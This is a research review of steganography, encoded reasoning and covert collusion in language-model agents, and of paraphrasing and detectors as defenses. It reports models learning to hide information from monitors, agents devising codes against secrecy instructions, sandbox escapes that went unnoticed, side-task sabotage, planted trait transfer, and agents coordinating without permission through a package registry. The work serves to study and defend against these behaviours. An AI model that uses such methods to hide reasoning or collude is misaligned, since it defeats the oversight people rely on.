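Schulz and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to hide information when rewarded for it. They asked a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to give ordinary answers to math questions while encoding five hidden values in each answer. The reward was the share of values that a program could decode, with a penalty if a monitor flagged the answer as suspicious.

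When the prompt supplied the values, the model only had to pass them on as a message, and it learned to do so almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. In another version, it had to compute each value from the one before and keep track of them in the hidden text. After 760 steps its accuracy was still only 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onward. It probably worked out the first values internally and then wrote them down, which is still only passing on a message.

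The exception was a packing problem, in which the model tries several combinations of items and keeps the best. A user hardly cares which combinations it tries, and the model learned to use that choice as a hidden scratchpad within about twenty training steps. A much larger Qwen model learned to do this even when only the final hidden answer earned a reward.

A faithful paraphraser would preserve this signal, because the combinations a solution tries are part of its content. To remove it, the defender would have to let a model that doesn't know the hidden task choose the combinations. The results probably overstate what ordinary training would produce, since the researchers asked the model to hide information and described the code in the prompt. When the model had to design its own code for hidden reasoning in the math answers, it did little better than chance.

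### Training with a paraphraser in the loop

With a paraphraser in the training loop, a model earns rewards only for signals that survive paraphrasing, and some kinds of signal can survive much more often than others. In the tests with planted codes, after aggressive paraphrasing, the receiver made the right loan decision 74 percent of the time when the signal was in the list style and 100 percent of the time when it was in the interpretation of the facts.

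A simple model of training shows how such a difference can build up. Each update multiplies the probability of an option by e^(ηR), where R is the option's average reward and η is the size of the update. The probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. After t updates, the ratio between the probabilities of two codes is

ratio = starting ratio × e^(ηt(R₁ − R₂))

Suppose a model starts out using the interpretation code in 1 percent of its summaries and the list-style code in the rest. With η = 0.1 and the success rates above as rewards, it would use the interpretation code in 96 percent of its summaries after 300 updates. Without the paraphraser, both codes would earn the same reward and the ratio wouldn't change. Using a paraphraser during training could therefore select for signals that paraphrasing can't remove.

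However, a paraphraser alone does little to encourage a model to hide its reasoning, because plain reasoning survives a faithful rewrite at least as well as any code does. The danger comes from also penalizing the content of the reasoning. The penalty discourages plain statements and the paraphraser makes codes in the wording useless, which leaves codes in the meaning as a way to hide reasoning. A developer who trains with a paraphraser should therefore be wary of adding such a penalty.

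This argument is based on incentives. The training experiments support it only indirectly, because Skaf et al. and Schulz et al. trained models against monitors that read the text, not paraphrasers that changed it.

A sender that adapts won't necessarily defeat a defense. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sender that evades detection while still letting the receiver recover the secret must represent the secret in a combination of features inside the model. For example, two features might each look random, but comparing them reveals a bit. Limiting the model's freedom to vary one of them should make the secret detectable again. The result is about detectors, but it suggests that a defender facing an adaptive sender can gain by reducing the number of things the sender can vary.

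### A paraphraser trained to translate a code

Anwar and colleagues rewarded a sender model for using code words when it tracked coin flips, with two code words for heads and two for tails. As a defense, they then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to paraphrase the sender's reasoning so that a sentinel that didn't know the code could use it too.

The main part of the paraphraser's reward was the steganographic gap, the receiver's advantage over the sentinel, with a minus sign:

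r_gap = −[(e_R − d_R) − (e_S − d_S)]

R stands for the receiver and S for the sentinel. For each of them, e is 1 if it answers correctly with the paraphrased reasoning and 0 if not, while d records the same thing when it has no reasoning to read. A second term stopped the paraphraser from closing the gap by deleting everything useful:

r_drop = −max(0, b_R − e_R)

Here b_R is 1 if the receiver answers correctly with the original reasoning. A third term deducted a point for output in the wrong format.

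Suppose both models would answer wrongly without help, but the original reasoning leads the receiver to the right answer. A rewrite that keeps the code helps only the receiver, so the gap term and the total are both −1. A rewrite that deletes the reasoning leaves both models wrong, so the gap term is 0, but the second term is −1 and the total is again −1. A rewrite that translates the code words into plain language leads both models to the right answer, and the total is 0.

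The reward has a loophole, because a rewrite that helped only the sentinel would score +1 on the gap term and −1 on the other, which also totals 0. The paraphraser evidently didn't exploit this, since the receiver's accuracy hardly changed. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained from reading the reasoning.

| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalized gap |
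|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| Trained without the gap term | 51.2 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Trained with the gap term | 51.1 | 48.0 | 0.06 |

The gap term made the difference. Without it, the paraphraser could satisfy its other two goals by leaving the code words where they were.

The trained paraphraser made the hidden reasoning readable but didn't stop it from reaching the receiver. That suits a developer who wants to monitor a chain of thought. If the sender and receiver were separate agents, the receiver would still get the message, so the defender would need a monitor to read the paraphrase and block it.

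The code was also very easy to decipher. The paraphraser only had to learn what four words stood for, and it was told that the text might contain code words. Anwar and colleagues found that when they made a sentinel think for longer about a version with only one code word for heads and one for tails, it worked out the meanings on its own more often and the gap shrank. A code that depended on a secret key, or that changed from one message to the next, would have no fixed dictionary for a paraphraser to learn.

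Training the paraphraser also required questions with known answers and a receiver that didn't deliberately answer badly. The sender stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the sender could adapt to the paraphraser. A stronger test would train the sender and paraphraser in turn, then check whether the paraphraser could translate codes it hadn't seen in training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

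A hidden signal can arise even when nothing rewards a model for sending one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. The researchers told a teacher that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that mentioned the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before (recounted in Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*). Teachers with broadly harmful behavior also passed it on through numbers.

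According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. The teacher acts as a sender and the student as a receiver, without any plan to communicate.

Such a signal can be very faint in each example, because the student learns from the whole dataset. Picking out one animal from a hundred takes 6.6 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per example when spread over 10,000 training examples. The student could still pick up the trait even if a defense removed nearly all of the signal from each example.

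Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through wording alone. They gave a teacher model that favored a particular animal 1,000 sentences on other subjects and told it to paraphrase them faithfully. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The researchers then trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favorite animal.

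The first student's preference was 19.1 percentage points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The effect was only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls. The trait passed on just as well when the sentences insulted the animal. After training on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of hostile statements about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins was 18.1 points higher than after training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases.

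In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a Llama model and a preference for tigers. They traced the transfer to a single steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts its behavior. Because the transfer also occurred in Llama, it is not limited to one company's models or training service.

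In these experiments, the signal came from the paraphraser itself, so a faithful rewrite isn't necessarily safe. Even if a paraphraser removes every trace of the original wording, its own word choices can carry its traits. A defender who cleans training data with a copy of the suspect model could therefore pass on the trait they meant to remove.

### Rewriting the data with a different model

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defense. They planted a trait on purpose, using a modified form of subliminal learning that also works between different models. The teacher, a Gemma model that favored a certain person, religion or country, wrote short answers to general questions, and filters removed answers that referred to its favorite. GPT-5.1-mini, which didn't have the trait, then rewrote every remaining answer. The table shows how often students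 trained on the data named the teacher's favorite as their own. Students trained on clean data almost never did.

| Teacher's favorite | GPT-4.1, original answers | GPT-4.1, rewritten answers | GPT-4.1 mini, original answers | GPT-4.1 mini, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

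Rewriting clearly didn't stop the transfer, but calling the reductions marginal, as Draganov and colleagues do, seems too harsh. The average rate fell from 58 to 36 percent, and in four of the eight cases the rate fell by at least half. It rose in one case, but each figure comes from about 50 questions, so that increase may be chance.

The disturbance worked better than looking for the signal. In the same experiment, a judge model told exactly how the trait had entered the data flagged no more than 6 percent of the answers, and removing those answers left the average at 51 percent. This supports the case for disturbing data that looks clean, even though the disturbance wasn't enough by itself.

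The signal that survived was probably in the content or tone of the answers. The teacher and students came from different companies, so the transfer can't have depended on quirks of shared weights. The transfer was also stronger when more open-ended questions gave the teacher more freedom in what to say. One answer in the data favoring the United Kingdom listed things people forget for a party. The paraphraser changed the British "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the teacher's choice of what to put on the list.

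Mixing in clean data may help more than further rounds of paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues found that transfer depended on the share of tainted examples rather than their number: 2,000 tainted examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. A defender could lower that share by having an unrelated model answer a random selection of the questions from scratch, which replaces the content as well as the wording.

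Ordinary subliminal learning seems more fragile. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when a Qwen student learned from data that GPT-4o had written. Gisler and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues weakened the transfer by rewording the student's task prompt so that it no longer matched the teacher's. Because this defense leaves the teacher's output unchanged, it is useful for number sequences, which a defender can't paraphrase without changing the data.

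### Does the training method matter?

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of training that leaves the model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a table with d rows and d columns, the correction is

ΔW = BA

where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

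Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) expected such limits to reduce the transfer of traits but found the opposite in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Subliminal learning was usually absent when they trained all the weights, while low-rank adaptation or an explicit penalty could produce a strong effect. They saw similar trends in Draganov and colleagues' attack. They suggest that these limits favor simple solutions. A student that can't make many separate adjustments may fit the teacher's data most easily by becoming more like the teacher in general. This would also fit Blank and colleagues' finding that the transfer runs along a single direction.

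*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without low-rank adaptation. Its teachers got their bias from a vector added to their internal activations, not from a prompt, and passed it on far more reliably than prompted teachers. A strong enough signal may therefore transfer when all the student's weights are trained. But Draganov and colleagues had less success with steered teachers than with prompted ones, even though the steered teachers expressed the trait openly in their answers. Training all the weights might reduce accidental transfer from a prompted teacher of the same model family, but a defender can't rely on it against every kind of hidden trait.

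## Tests on frontier models and groups of agents

Signals that researchers plant or train into small models show what a defense can remove, but not whether frontier models, the most capable of their time, hide anything. Perturbing the outputs of frontier models can help test whether they do.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 paraphrasing benchmark, looked for encoded reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the method that the loan experiment later checked. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of the model correctly solved a math problem, and had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model (the network before reinforcement learning) on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the wording stored hidden steps, the copy trained on paraphrases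 should have solved fewer problems.

The two copies scored almost the same on MATH, a collection of competition problems. With 1,500 answers from each, chance alone can produce a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a code that helped only occasionally. Smaller base models solved far fewer problems, but which texts they had learned from made little difference to their scores either.

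Models did poorly if they learned to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The copies therefore benefited from the content of the reasoning, not just from the extra computation that a model gets by writing more text.

Roger also tried noise injection, deleting words at random before training a model on the texts. Deleting 5 percent of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20 percent lowered it a lot. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for originals and paraphrases, whereas it should have fallen more for the originals if they contained a fragile code. This is weak evidence against such a code, because models have trouble learning from badly damaged text whether or not it contains one.

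A more direct test would paraphrase the reasoning while the model is still working, but the interruption can disrupt that reasoning. In an exploratory run, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into labeled blocks cut its accuracy on MATH by 7 percent. An evaluator who had also paraphrased the blocks could have mistaken that loss for the effect of removing a hidden code from the reasoning.

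Anthropic repeated the training experiment for Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in the model's system card, a safety report published in February 2026. This time the texts were 11,000 math transcripts, and the paraphraser was the newer Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions made it reproduce long passages less often. The two copies got very similar scores on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition that each attempted 16 times. With so few problems, a difference of several points could still be due to chance.

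Anthropic concluded that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on math tasks is probably understandable to people. The test was expensive, so the company ran it on a version from before training ended. It expects the final model to give similar results, because most of the reinforcement learning was already done and encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually.

Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other frontier developer had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. That same month, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, listed opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to risk.

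### What a match or a gap could mean

Anwar and colleagues object that neither possible result of the training experiment has a single explanation.

| Result | Explanation if the model uses a code | Explanation if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies do equally well | The paraphraser left the code intact, or neither copy learned to use it | There was nothing to remove |
| The copy trained on paraphrases does worse | The paraphraser removed the code | The paraphraser dropped real steps, or its style was harder to learn |

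A paraphraser can easily leave a code readable, as the mild paraphraser did with five of the six codes in the loan experiment. Using one Claude model to paraphrase another's output adds a risk, because research on subliminal learning has shown that a paraphraser's wording can pass traits to related models.

Both copies may also have failed to learn the code. Suppose the original model solves 95 percent of the problems and both copies solve 85 percent. The 10-point gap could come from a code that is too hard to learn from 10,000 examples. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by comparing the copies with the original model as well as with each other. If the copy trained on paraphrases also solves 95 percent, it has matched the original model without the original wording.

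Roger's results include a performance gap that may not involve a hidden code. When the paraphraser rewrote each text in several chunks, the copy trained on the result did slightly worse than the copy trained on whole-text paraphrases. The chunks had a less consistent style, which may have made them harder to learn from.

Even so, a match puts a limit on how much a code in the wording could contribute. Suppose a copy solves 40 percent of the problems without any reasoning, 90 percent after learning from the originals and 88 percent after learning from the paraphrases. Learning from the original reasoning then adds 50 points, and about 2 of them, or 4 percent, depend on something the paraphraser removed. This estimate would be too low if the paraphrases were otherwise easier to learn from, because that could offset the loss of a code.

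The limit does not cover codes carried by the meaning of the text. It also applies only to mathematics, where a model has little reason to hide its reasoning. A model that wrote plainly about algebra might still use a code when working on something its overseers had forbidden.

Anthropic tried to remove one incentive for hiding by not basing rewards on what Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning. A technical error broke this rule in less than 0.01 percent of training episodes. The model also first learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which would tend to keep the style of its own reasoning close to ordinary language.

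The same system card reports results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model did have something to hide. The agent is instructed to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a weaker monitor suspicious. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 18 percent of runs, more than earlier models did when the monitor could read their reasoning. A model can hide its plan without a code by leaving it out of the text, and paraphrasing the text would not disrupt that plan.

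### What newer models can keep out of their reasoning

Later models seem to be better at this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs before companies release new models. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

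In one test, models were told to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute had no figures on how often models do this without instructions. The result is also far from being evidence of hidden codes, because leaving something out is easier than writing it in a form that only the intended reader can use.

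AISI also measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any intermediate steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model. A model that can do this has less need for encoded reasoning, and text-based defenses can't affect steps it never writes down. It may also be able to use more complicated codes than the models of 2023, when Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing.

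In another experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

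*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text to begin with also reason better without writing anything down. Pachocki and colleagues expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call control and unwritten reasoning imperfect measures of the problem.

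### Agents that develop a code by working together

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether two frontier agents can develop a code during a job, without training or prior agreement. In their simulated security incident, the sender knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this secret. It wrote updates about a public report that didn't contain the answer. The receiver read each update and then blocked one connection.

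A monitor that saw only the report and the update could reject anything suspicious. After each round, both agents learned whether the receiver had blocked the right connection, and their team scored a point if it had. The agents therefore had a reason to break the secrecy rule but no way to do so openly.

Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was always both the receiver and the monitor. The table shows results from checks at the end of the games. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and a rejected update counted as a failure.

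| Sender | Receiver blocked the right connection | Updates the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sol and Terra established a channel in all ten games, and Opus did in three. Luna's updates mostly got through but conveyed nothing to the receiver, while the monitor stopped nearly all of Sonnet's. These figures measure ability under a strong incentive, not how often agents leak secrets in ordinary work, where success seldom depends entirely on information they have to withhold.

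The receiver had learned to decode its partner's wording. When Dineen and colleagues gave it the same updates from Sol but deleted the receiver's history, it was right only 26.2 percent of the time. When they swapped in Sol's update about a different connection, the receiver blocked that connection in all 160 cases. The monitor had not seen the earlier rounds, so it could not learn the code.

Paraphrasing the final updates worked well at first. A separate copy of Sol, which didn't know the secret, rewrote them, and the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 percent. By the capacity formula for a choice among four options, this reduces the channel's capacity from about 1.9 bits per update to 0.14. Many of the rewrites also changed facts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount on the 28 updates where the original was sound and the paraphraser kept its facts. The receiver got all 28 right before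 paraphrasing and 12 after.

The protection was much weaker when the paraphraser was present from the first round. Dineen and colleagues ran three such games. All the pairs learned more slowly than pairs without a paraphraser, but by round 60 their receivers were right 75, 87.5 and 87.5 percent of the time. This equals 0.8 to 1.3 bits per update, about six to nine times as much as got through when the paraphraser was added late.

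Three games are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the signal may have come from factual changes the paraphraser made. But the sender never received the rewritten text. Its only feedback was which connection the receiver chose, and that was enough for the pair to find signals that survived paraphrasing. A test that adds a paraphraser to an existing channel can therefore greatly overestimate how well the paraphraser will work in regular use.

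The results also suggest that a defender could disrupt what the receiver remembers instead of what it reads. Deleting its whole history reduced it to guessing. With only the last eight rounds kept, Sol was still right 95.6 percent of the time, so a defender would have to clear the history often. Another option is to withhold feedback. In a simpler game, where the sender chose among four ready-made summaries, Dineen and colleagues stopped telling some pairs after round eight whether they had succeeded. Those pairs finished about 29 percentage points below pairs that kept getting feedback.

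Both measures make the agents worse at legitimate teamwork, and neither works when the agents share a code from the start. For one set of messages, Sol senders and receivers independently favored the same way of matching messages to secret values. A new receiver then identified every value correctly before the pair had played any rounds.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

A defender who suspects that two agents share a code can test for it by paraphrasing, without changing any live messages. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (October 2026), Kevin Denamganaï replays an agent's recorded prompt many times, sometimes with the original message and sometimes with a paraphrase. If the agent responds to a code in the wording, the paraphrase should change its actions. Denamganaï then gives the same messages to an outsider, a fresh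 copy of the same model that has the same role and public information but lacks the agent's private instructions and notes.

For each agent, the change in behavior is the total variation distance between its actions a after the original and after the paraphrase:

d = ½ Σ |P(a | original) − P(a | paraphrase)|

The result of the test is the gap between the two agents:

gap = d(partner) − d(outsider)

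Suppose the partner lowers its price in 80 percent of replays with the original message but only 20 percent with the paraphrase, and otherwise keeps it the same. Its distance is 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price in 50 percent of replays with the original and 45 percent with the paraphrase, its distance is 0.05, and the gap between the two distances is 0.55. Agents' replies also vary by chance, so Denamganaï subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the original message.

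Unlike the steganographic gap, this test measures what the agents do in their own task, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the payload is about.

Denamganaï tested the defense in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same DeepSeek model. A monitor model also checked every seller's messages for collusion. Each kind of market ran ten times.

| Kind of market | Gap | 95 percent interval | Markets the monitor flagged |
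|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a reward | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and an openly stated plan | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and a hidden code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |

The gap was large only when there was a code. In a fifth kind of market, where one seller used the code and also stated a plan, the gap was 0.48 when the plan matched the code and 0.53 when it contradicted the code. None of the three kinds of market without a code produced a false alarm. But each interval pools ten markets, so the false-alarm rate for a single market is unknown.

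The monitor flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, more than the six it flagged among those with a hidden code. These false alarms are partly understandable, because the sellers in the markets without collusion talked openly about minimum prices. When the monitor read only the messages of the seller who was sending the signals, it flagged none of the 50 markets, not even those in which the seller openly stated a plan.

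This was an easy case for the new test. A script wrote the signaling seller's messages, the partner was told explicitly how to read them, and neither the seller nor the partner had reason to expect a test. The code also depended on a detail of the wording that paraphrasing almost always removed. The test can't detect a code carried by the meaning, or by wording that survives the paraphrase. *Hidden in Plain Text*, which Denamganaï cites, trained models to send one bit through paraphrasers, and the receiver could still read it more than 90 percent of the time.

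Even a code that paraphrasing removes could escape detection if the outsider knows it too. The outsider shares the partner's weights, so it would react to any code that comes from those weights, which would make the gap smaller. An outsider that could read earlier rounds and their results might also learn codes like those in the security game, which the receiver learned from such rounds. Denamganaï proposes comparing several outsiders, including one from another company and one with a summary of the pair's past exchanges, to find out where a code comes from.

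### Statistics across many agents

A defender can replay a prompt only with the log and access to the model. Nobody has both for every agent in a market where the agents belong to competing companies. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a detector for this situation that uses only messages, tool calls and their timing.

The detector combines several kinds of weak evidence from many agents and many rounds. It measures how well an agent's messages predict an outcome that should be independent of them, such as which competitor wins an auction. It also shuffles the agents' identities in the records to test whether particular agents work together more than chance would explain, and checks for unusual wording, timing and use of tools. To control false alarms, Ghanem runs the detector on groups known not to collude and sets the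 threshold so that only 1 percent, or 0.1 percent, of them trigger it.

Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works. The tables of results in the August 2026 paper contain placeholder numbers, labeled as such, that show what the results might look like. The theoretical limit on detection is more useful. Let α be the false-alarm rate and let ε be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between innocent and colluding behavior, measured with natural logarithms. No detector that relies on this behavior can catch colluding groups at a rate higher than

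α + √(ε/2)

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the defender would catch at most 6 percent of colluding groups. If the defender sees only a quarter of the messages, ε falls to about a quarter of its value and the limit drops to 3.5 percent.

Evidence adds up as a group keeps colluding. If each of 100 independent rounds contributes 0.005, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises to 51 percent. Ghanem describes a rate of hidden communication below which detection is no better than chance, but that rate must depend on how long the defender watches.

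Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if collusion is rare. Suppose one group in a hundred colludes and the detector catches every one of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about half of its alarms would still be wrong. An investigator could use the alarms to decide which groups to examine more closely, but not to punish anyone automatically.

Ghanem's analysis assumes that the monitor only observes. A monitor that also delayed messages, limited their number or inserted probes might do better, and Ghanem suggests researching this.

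### Real incidents

No documented deployment of paraphrasing, resampling, noise or random audits appears to have stopped AI agents that were actually coordinating in secret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission by using a package registry as a message board. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also mentions an incident of unintended behavior during the institute's own testing. Paraphrasing the authorized messages of OpenAI's agents would not have affected the board. Paraphrasing the board's posts would have preserved any plan written in plain language, and closing the board was the more direct remedy.

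The lack of recorded cases in which a defense stopped hidden coordination is weak evidence that there was none to stop. A paraphraser that destroys a hidden message usually destroys the evidence of it too, because the receiver fails to act. To find out whether a defense is removing hidden messages, an operator would have to save the original messages, replay some of them to the receiver in isolation, and compare its actions with those that followed the paraphrases.

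## What perturbation costs

A paraphraser changes every text it handles, whether or not the text contains a hidden message. If collusion is rare, nearly all of the damage is to texts with no hidden message.

### Lost quality

In Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 tests, paraphrasing lowered the quality of open-ended answers by 8 percent but did little harm to math solutions. A math solution depends on a few insights that a weaker model can restate, while the quality of an open-ended answer probably depends more on how well it reads.

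Roger and Greenblatt expected a negligible loss wherever a large model's main advantage is producing insights a reader can follow. They thought this was often true of programming, planning, mathematics, medicine and law. They expected worse results for poetry and for edits meant to make a text clearer. Later measurements suggest that their forecast for medicine was optimistic.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether language models preserve a sentence's degree of certainty when they paraphrase it. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but a Qwen model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease. Across five models, 24 to 38 percent of paraphrased radiology sentences expressed either more or less certainty than the originals, and most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

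Half of those sentences were chosen because they contained words like "suggests", so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary medical text. When the models rewrote the findings of whole reports, only 2 to 5 percent of the statements changed in certainty, but Belem and colleagues have not checked that measurement against human judgments.

Better models and instructions help only partly. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27 percent of the radiology sentences, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29 percent. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing reduced the average rate for scientific findings from 51 to 40 percent.

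### What goes wrong in a rewrite

The loan experiment of Anwar and colleagues shows what an aggressive paraphraser can do to figures. A judge model compared 600 summaries with their rewrites. It found damaged content in 16 percent of the aggressive rewrites, ranging from 12 to 24 percent depending on the code in the summary, and in 3 percent of the mild ones. These are some of the errors:

| Original summary | Aggressive rewrite | What changed |
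|---|---|---|
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenditures of $18,742 | Expenses became twelve times as high |
| Self-employed for 12 years | "A decade and a half" | The applicant gained three years of experience |
| Expenses of $71,190 and income of $50,671 | Costs exceed earnings | The size of the shortfall disappeared |
| Full-time job | Permanent position | The rewrite made a different claim about the job |
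| 16 years as a warehouse supervisor | The section breaks off | The applicant's work history disappeared |

The 16 percent figure is rough. One rewrite that the judge marked as damaged only spelled out the dollar amounts. The judge was also the same Qwen model that wrote the paraphrases, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the errors mattered by having a model decide on 2,000 loan applications from ordinary summaries without any code. The table shows how often it decided correctly.

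| Summary | All applications | Should be accepted | Should be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild rewrite | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive rewrite | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points under the aggressive paraphraser, but the model approved more applications because vague wording had removed warning signs such as high expenses. Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 good applicants and 1,000 bad ones. Its bad loans would rise from 330 to 410, while the number of good applicants it turns away would fall from 290 to 260. If a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost customer, the total cost of the lender's mistakes would rise by 19 percent.

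A more capable paraphraser can still change facts. In the security game of Dineen and colleagues, a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 160 updates. In 45 of them, it described logs that were available or awaiting review as being under active review. A security team might assume that someone had already started work on those logs. All 45 errors were of this kind, so the error rate may not generalize to other texts.

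### Chains of rewrites

Agents often work in a chain, with each one restating a task for the next. Each sees only the version it received, so a fact dropped in one rewrite is usually lost for good. The data processing inequality applies to honest content as well as to hidden messages. If each rewrite independently damages 3 percent of messages, 83 percent are intact after six rewrites. With a damage rate of 16 percent, only 35 percent are.

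Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured this kind of loss with briefs that each contained 12 facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. Six agents in a row restated each brief, in one of five formats. When a strong model did all the restating, at least 97 percent of questions about the facts could be answered correctly from the last version. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 61 to 82 percent. Defenders may well choose a paraphraser of about that size, because small models are cheap to run and less likely to be able to interpret a code. Dimgba and Williams used one with 2 billion parameters.

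These agents only had to repeat the brief. A paraphraser that also has to change the wording would probably lose more of it. Zeng cites another experiment in which accuracy fell from 91 to 23 percent over five stages, and suggests that such large drops happen when each stage transforms the content or when the model is weak.

When told to write prose and copy every name and number exactly, the small model kept 96 percent of the facts in its first restatement but lost another 14.5 percentage points over the next five. When it had to fill in a form with fixed fields, it kept 80 percent at first and then lost 4.7 points more. A fixed form therefore slows the later loss of facts, although a weak model makes more mistakes when filling it in. Copying names and numbers exactly also preserves any payload hidden in them.

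Once an error is in the chain, it tends to stay. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third restatement. The wrong name was still there after the sixth in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The right name appeared nowhere else in the brief, so later agents couldn't correct it. The twelvefold error in the loan summary would have been easier to catch, because the same rewrite still stated that yearly earnings exceeded costs by $9,658.

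Paraphrasing can also weaken hedges. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. For scientific findings, Belem and colleagues saw most of the change in the first rewrite and little afterwards.

A defender needs randomness against a sender that can learn the paraphraser's habits, but randomness also affects how much paraphrasing damages the text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate news articles into another language and back, up to 100 times. By the tenth round of one chain through Thai, a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle had become a bus that was fined. More facts disappeared when the model chose its words more randomly. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Belem and colleagues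 found, by contrast, that certainty changed more often when the model always picked the most likely word. More random paraphrasing may therefore preserve more hedges but lose more facts, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

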